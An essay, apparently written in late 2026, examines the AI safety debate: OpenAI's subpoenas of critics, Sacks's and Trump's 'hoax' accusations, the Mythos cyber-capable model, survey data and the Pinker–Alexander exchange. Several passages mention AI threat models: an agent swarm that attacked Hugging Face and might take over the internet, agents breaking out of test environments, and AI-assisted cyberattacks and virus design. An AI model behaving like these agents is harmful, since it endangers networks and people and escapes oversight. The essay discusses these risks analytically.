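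OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Johnston later said that insurance brokers refused to cover his group after reading about the affair. If so, the subpoena harmed the group, whatever OpenAI intended. Calvin pointed out that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI for how it gathered evidence in the Musk case. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, describes a ruling of 29 August that blocked further requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company. These court decisions offer little evidence of intent, because a judge can find a request premature without finding that it was meant to intimidate anyone.

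The fairest comment came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment. He wrote that speaking up was possibly a risk to his whole career, but that the subpoenas didn't "seem great". He agreed with Kwon that Musk was out to get the company, but thought OpenAI had plenty of public facts to fight him with and shouldn't become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* adds that he blamed abuses of power on many small, borderline choices that nobody resists. He could object to the subpoenas without deciding whether his colleagues were lying about why they had sent them.

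Four days after Calvin's post, Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and blamed it for the spread of state AI laws. OpenAI and the White House both suspected that a wealthy company was using a safety campaign to hurt its competitors, though they were attacking different people and there is no sign that they coordinated. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, defended Anthropic, and that Amodei, while rebutting Sacks, aligned himself with Vice President Vance's hopes for beneficial AI.

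Calvin and Kwon also disagreed about policy. While SB 53 was still under negotiation, OpenAI had asked the governor to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. Calvin thought this could let OpenAI and other big developers escape the law's main requirements. Kwon called it a comment about "harmonization" and denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill. People could have settled the disagreement by comparing the requirements of the federal agreement with those of SB 53, but most of the argument was about who paid whom.

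Calvin contributed to that by listing former clients of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, including Boeing and the Weinstein Company. thezvi went further, calling the restructuring "one of the greatest thefts in human history" and the talk of links to Musk probably "an op". Lehane's former clients are poor grounds for judging the letter to the governor, just as money from Musk, had there been any, would have been poor grounds for judging SB 53.

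### Washington and the Mythos model

In 2025, suspicion of people who warned about AI was close to official policy in the United States. Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". In June the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary said governments had for too long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

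The tone changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic let a small number of companies try Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes officials discussing a formal government review of new models before their release. President Biden had required companies to share safety tests with the government, and Trump had revoked that order on the first day of his second term. The White House now objected to Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to about 120. Google, Microsoft and xAI promised the renamed institute early access to their models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, told Fox News that AI might need something like the process for approving drugs.

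Anthropic's leaders had warned about dangerous models for years without persuading these officials. The White House seems to have responded instead to what the models could do. *The End of the AI Binary* (Frazier, 2026), by a commentator at a conservative institute, reports that the British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and a new OpenAI model and found that an attacker with little skill could use them to carry out extensive cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute doesn't sell AI, so an official who thought Amodei was a fear-monger could accept the result without changing his opinion of Amodei.

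The test was about cyberattacks, though, not extinction. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, joked that Sacks's "doomer industrial complex" now included a growing number of federal agencies. One of them, the National Security Agency, was using Mythos to look for security flaws in Microsoft's products. Its staff may well think talk of extinction is silly. Calling them doomers repeats Sacks's mistake of using one word for people with different fears, even if the columnist means it as a compliment.

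Frazier argued that someone can want AI to spread quickly and still not want hackers to get the strongest tools before hospitals and water systems can defend themselves. He said the division between "accelerationists" and "doomers" had collapsed and had always been a false choice.

He was too optimistic about the collapse. By August Sacks was mocking a proposed federal testing body. Critics had also begun to suspect the administration's motives, worrying that it would hold back models it considered "woke" or use reviews to demand favours from the companies.

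### Trump's hoax posts

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", Trump attacked the warnings in posts on Truth Social. He wrote that fears of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity, "and all other things bad", were a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Read literally, that includes voice cloning and password theft as well as extinction. He also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which would have been unnecessary if none of the risks were real.

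Trump compared fears about AI safety to the Russia investigation, Ukraine and his two impeachments, as Stan (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster, Trump says of AI safety fears*. He then asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

Trump's question is a good one, but it undermines his allies' argument. Sacks thinks companies want rules that would help them. Vance said much the same in September, when he compared the campaign for regulation to a possible Trojan horse that would protect the biggest companies, according to the partisan newsletter Dossier. If they're right, the answer to Trump is that those companies expect the rules to benefit them, not bankrupt them. If Trump is right, Amodei and Altman are asking for something that could destroy their businesses, which people rarely do to make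 money. They might still be foolish, as Trump seemed to suggest, but that wouldn't make their warnings a hoax.

Both men could be partly right about different rules. A modest testing requirement might help a large developer while a strict limit on training could ruin it, and executives who ask for the first may end up with the second. Companies have often supported rules that helped them. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco, and its smaller rivals called the bill the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Industry leaders who asked for rules they expected to ruin them are much harder to think of. So people should look closely at what a particular bill would cost large developers.

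Few of the president's posts concerned the danger itself. Amodei had predicted that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could become capable of taking over the entire internet, and could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage if nobody put safeguards in place. Someone could dispute this alarming claim by arguing that network defences will improve faster than the agents, or that running so large a swarm would take more computing power than it could steal. LeCun's view that the July attack was an engineering failure at least addresses the attack itself. Comparing the prediction to an impeachment doesn't help anyone decide whether to improve their defences.

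According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the wave of warnings was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the elections and the threat from open-source AI. On the day of the posts, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during a live interview at the podcast's conference, and the two agreed that there was too much alarmism. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI, so Huang has a strong interest in reassuring people.

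Dossier described Coxon, Amodei, Altman, their donors and the proposed outside evaluators as a single movement of "doomers" who wanted a cartel and a "U.N. for AI". It presented Amodei's decision to agree with Coxon instead of condemning him as suspicious. But it is hard to see them as one cartel, because Coxon had accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and OpenAI's president had helped pay for a campaign against strict state laws.

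The newsletter did point out that Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who has given large sums to AI safety groups, was also an early investor in Anthropic. That is a good reason to check whether the groups he supports go easy on the company. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, which had received millions from his foundation, organised the statement that called Anthropic unsafe.

### What happened to the word "alarmist" in the climate debate

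Trump also said that the people demanding guardrails for AI had warned about climate change, which he calls a hoax as well. He meant this to discredit them, but the climate record doesn't support his argument.

For decades, opponents of cutting emissions have called climate scientists alarmists, and supporters of cuts have called the opponents deniers. In 2015 the Associated Press advised its journalists to avoid both "deniers" and "skeptics" and refer instead to people who reject mainstream climate science. That wording was fairer, but none of these labels was evidence of how much the planet would warm.

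Temperature measurements could test the climate warnings. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 temperature projections, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, and so were another four once the researchers allowed for differences between the actual emissions and other influences on the climate and those the modellers had assumed. So the scientists whom critics called alarmists had mostly got global temperature right. Some campaigners, however, went further than the science and predicted events by dates that passed without them, which gave critics real errors to quote.

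Accusations of alarmism may even have had the opposite effect to the one critics wanted. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists tended to underestimate some effects of warming because their profession values restraint and they avoid conclusions that sound dramatic. If AI researchers do the same, their public warnings may be milder than their private views, though nobody seems to have tested this. But a frightening forecast can also win a young AI researcher a large audience, which is an incentive to exaggerate.

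The comparison has limits, because extinction risk can't be measured the way temperature can. People can check nearer-term forecasts, such as whether AI agents break out of test environments or how much AI systems contribute to their own development, but someone who is right about these could still be wrong about extinction.

### Advocates who answer arguments with motives

Critics of AI warnings often explain why people believe them without first showing that the warnings are false. Andrew Ng does this in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), a letter about why some people who know a lot about AI warn of extinction. He mentions companies that want governments to burden their competitors, and entrepreneurs who use the supposed danger to interest investors. He has argued about the danger itself elsewhere, but in this letter he assumes that the scenarios draw more on science fiction than on science,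 so a reader who doubts that learns only why other people might be mistaken.

Advocates also question their critics' motives, usually by pointing to industry money. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported in 2025 that Silicon Valley executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into political committees favourable to AI. Tech Oversight's *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?* lists 86 Meta lobbyists and describes "small business" groups that receive funding from Google, Apple and Amazon and send officials scripted letters. It also describes a group backed by Andreessen's firm that ran more than 90 advertisements against AB 1064, a California bill to protect children from harmful chatbots.

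Voters should know who paid for an advertisement, especially one that looks like the work of local shopkeepers. But testing the advertisements' claim that AB 1064 was an "education ban" requires reading the bill to see whether a school could still use a chatbot to teach fractions. An unpaid teacher who opposed the bill because she feared losing a useful tool would also deserve an answer about whether she could keep using it.

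Both camps also cite credentials. Advocates of a pause mention Hinton's Nobel Prize, while the writer Richard Hanania introduces an email discussion with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker by calling him one of "the smartest anti-doomers alive" (Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*). Credentials do little to settle the debate when equally distinguished people disagree. The label "anti-doomer" also fits Pinker imperfectly, since he signed the MisAnthropic Statement alongside Soares, who expects AI to kill everyone.

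### Why people rejected the extinction statement

Most people didn't follow these disputes closely, and motives may matter less to them than to the people posting on X. After the one-sentence extinction statement appeared in 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with it, and why. Two researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and one answer could count under several. The numbers of people are calculated from the percentages in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

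| Reason for disagreeing | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% | 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 |

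None of the themes concerns the motives of the people who issued the warning. The researchers reported one theme that only two people mentioned, so they would probably have reported one about greed or fear-mongering if more than a handful had raised it. Many respondents did think the statement was exaggerated. One called takeover scenarios "massively exaggerated", and another complained that people focus too much on "doom and gloom". But they were calling the statement alarmist, and their reasons mostly concerned AI or more urgent problems, above all climate change.

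This is decent evidence that in 2023 people could reject the warning without thinking about who profited from it, but it doesn't show that motives don't matter to them now. The respondents were explaining their reaction to a sentence, not to Altman or Amodei, and Sacks had not yet made his accusations. They came from an online panel that the researchers didn't adjust to match the population. People also don't always know why they believe something. Someone who distrusts technology companies may write "it's not nuclear war bad" because it's the first objection they think of.

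There is little evidence about how the later accusations affected public opinion. Researchers have sorted news articles by the harms they mention, but nobody seems to have counted how often journalists report a speaker's motive, or whether they also discuss the danger. Two weeks after Trump's posts, most Americans still thought AI was developing too fast, but that doesn't show the posts had no effect, because nobody knows what people would have said without them. The posts may have reassured some of Trump's supporters and alarmed some of his opponents.

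### Pinker and Alexander

Late in 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger of AI seriously, grew so frustrated with Pinker's social media posts that he challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter, saying that such debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth. By Alexander's account, Pinker apologised for any offence, denied having attacked anyone personally, and explained why he thought AI might not be so dangerous.

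Pinker had been harsher in 2023. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a passage in which he wrote that discussions of AI as an existential threat were cut off from psychology, the history of technology and everything else "outside the theater of the imagination". People who worried about it, he wrote, started with a couple of assumptions and kept "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". This is a reasonable argument, since a long chain of doubtful steps is weaker than it looks. But he also tied these people to the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which he said had gone from preventing malaria to "seeding the galaxy with supercomputers", though someone can fear AI without sharing that goal.

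Pinker begins his open letter by objecting that people who predict doom treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that is "good at solving some problems but not others" and is "inherently limited by knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation".

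In his reply, Alexander calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and says he would enjoy watching him "squirm" on a stage while trying to reconcile it with his standing as a leading intellectual. He adds that he suggested a debate only because California law forbids duels. This is a personal attack that draws on Pinker's reputation. Alexander then compares what both of them had predicted with what happened, which almost nobody did in the arguments over subpoenas and hoaxes.

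In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that early language models couldn't say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get such questions right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly. In 2023 Pinker noticed that models failed to infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening must also be alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander chose these examples to criticise Pinker, so he had reason to leave out Pinker's better forecasts. They are still a good reason to give less weight to Pinker's predictions about what AI won't be able to do.

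Alexander also answers the objection that intelligence isn't one thing. Animals and people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he cites research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' test scores. He compares Pinker's argument to a joke paper claiming that machines can never be bigger than humans, because size isn't a single quantity either. A snake is longer than a man but thinner, yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than both, and in the same way GPT-6 is cleverer than GPT-2.

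That argument is convincing about GPT-6, but its next step is less certain. Alexander expects improvement to stop somewhere and says that nobody has a compelling reason to think it will stop just below human ability. We can't say exactly when a growing boy will stop growing either, but we know he won't reach four metres because we've seen adults. Nobody has seen a fully developed AI, so we don't have the same kind of evidence about its limits. Pinker would need evidence of a limit, and the limits he has suggested so far have turned out to be too low.

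Pinker's point about observation and experiment is harder to answer with test scores. A system that designs a virus still has to test whether the virus works, and the experimenter's intelligence doesn't make cells in a dish grow faster. A cleverer system would waste fewer experiments, but the number it still needed would greatly affect how dangerous it could become and how much warning people would get. Neither Pinker's mistake about the trophies nor his Harvard professorship helps to estimate that number.
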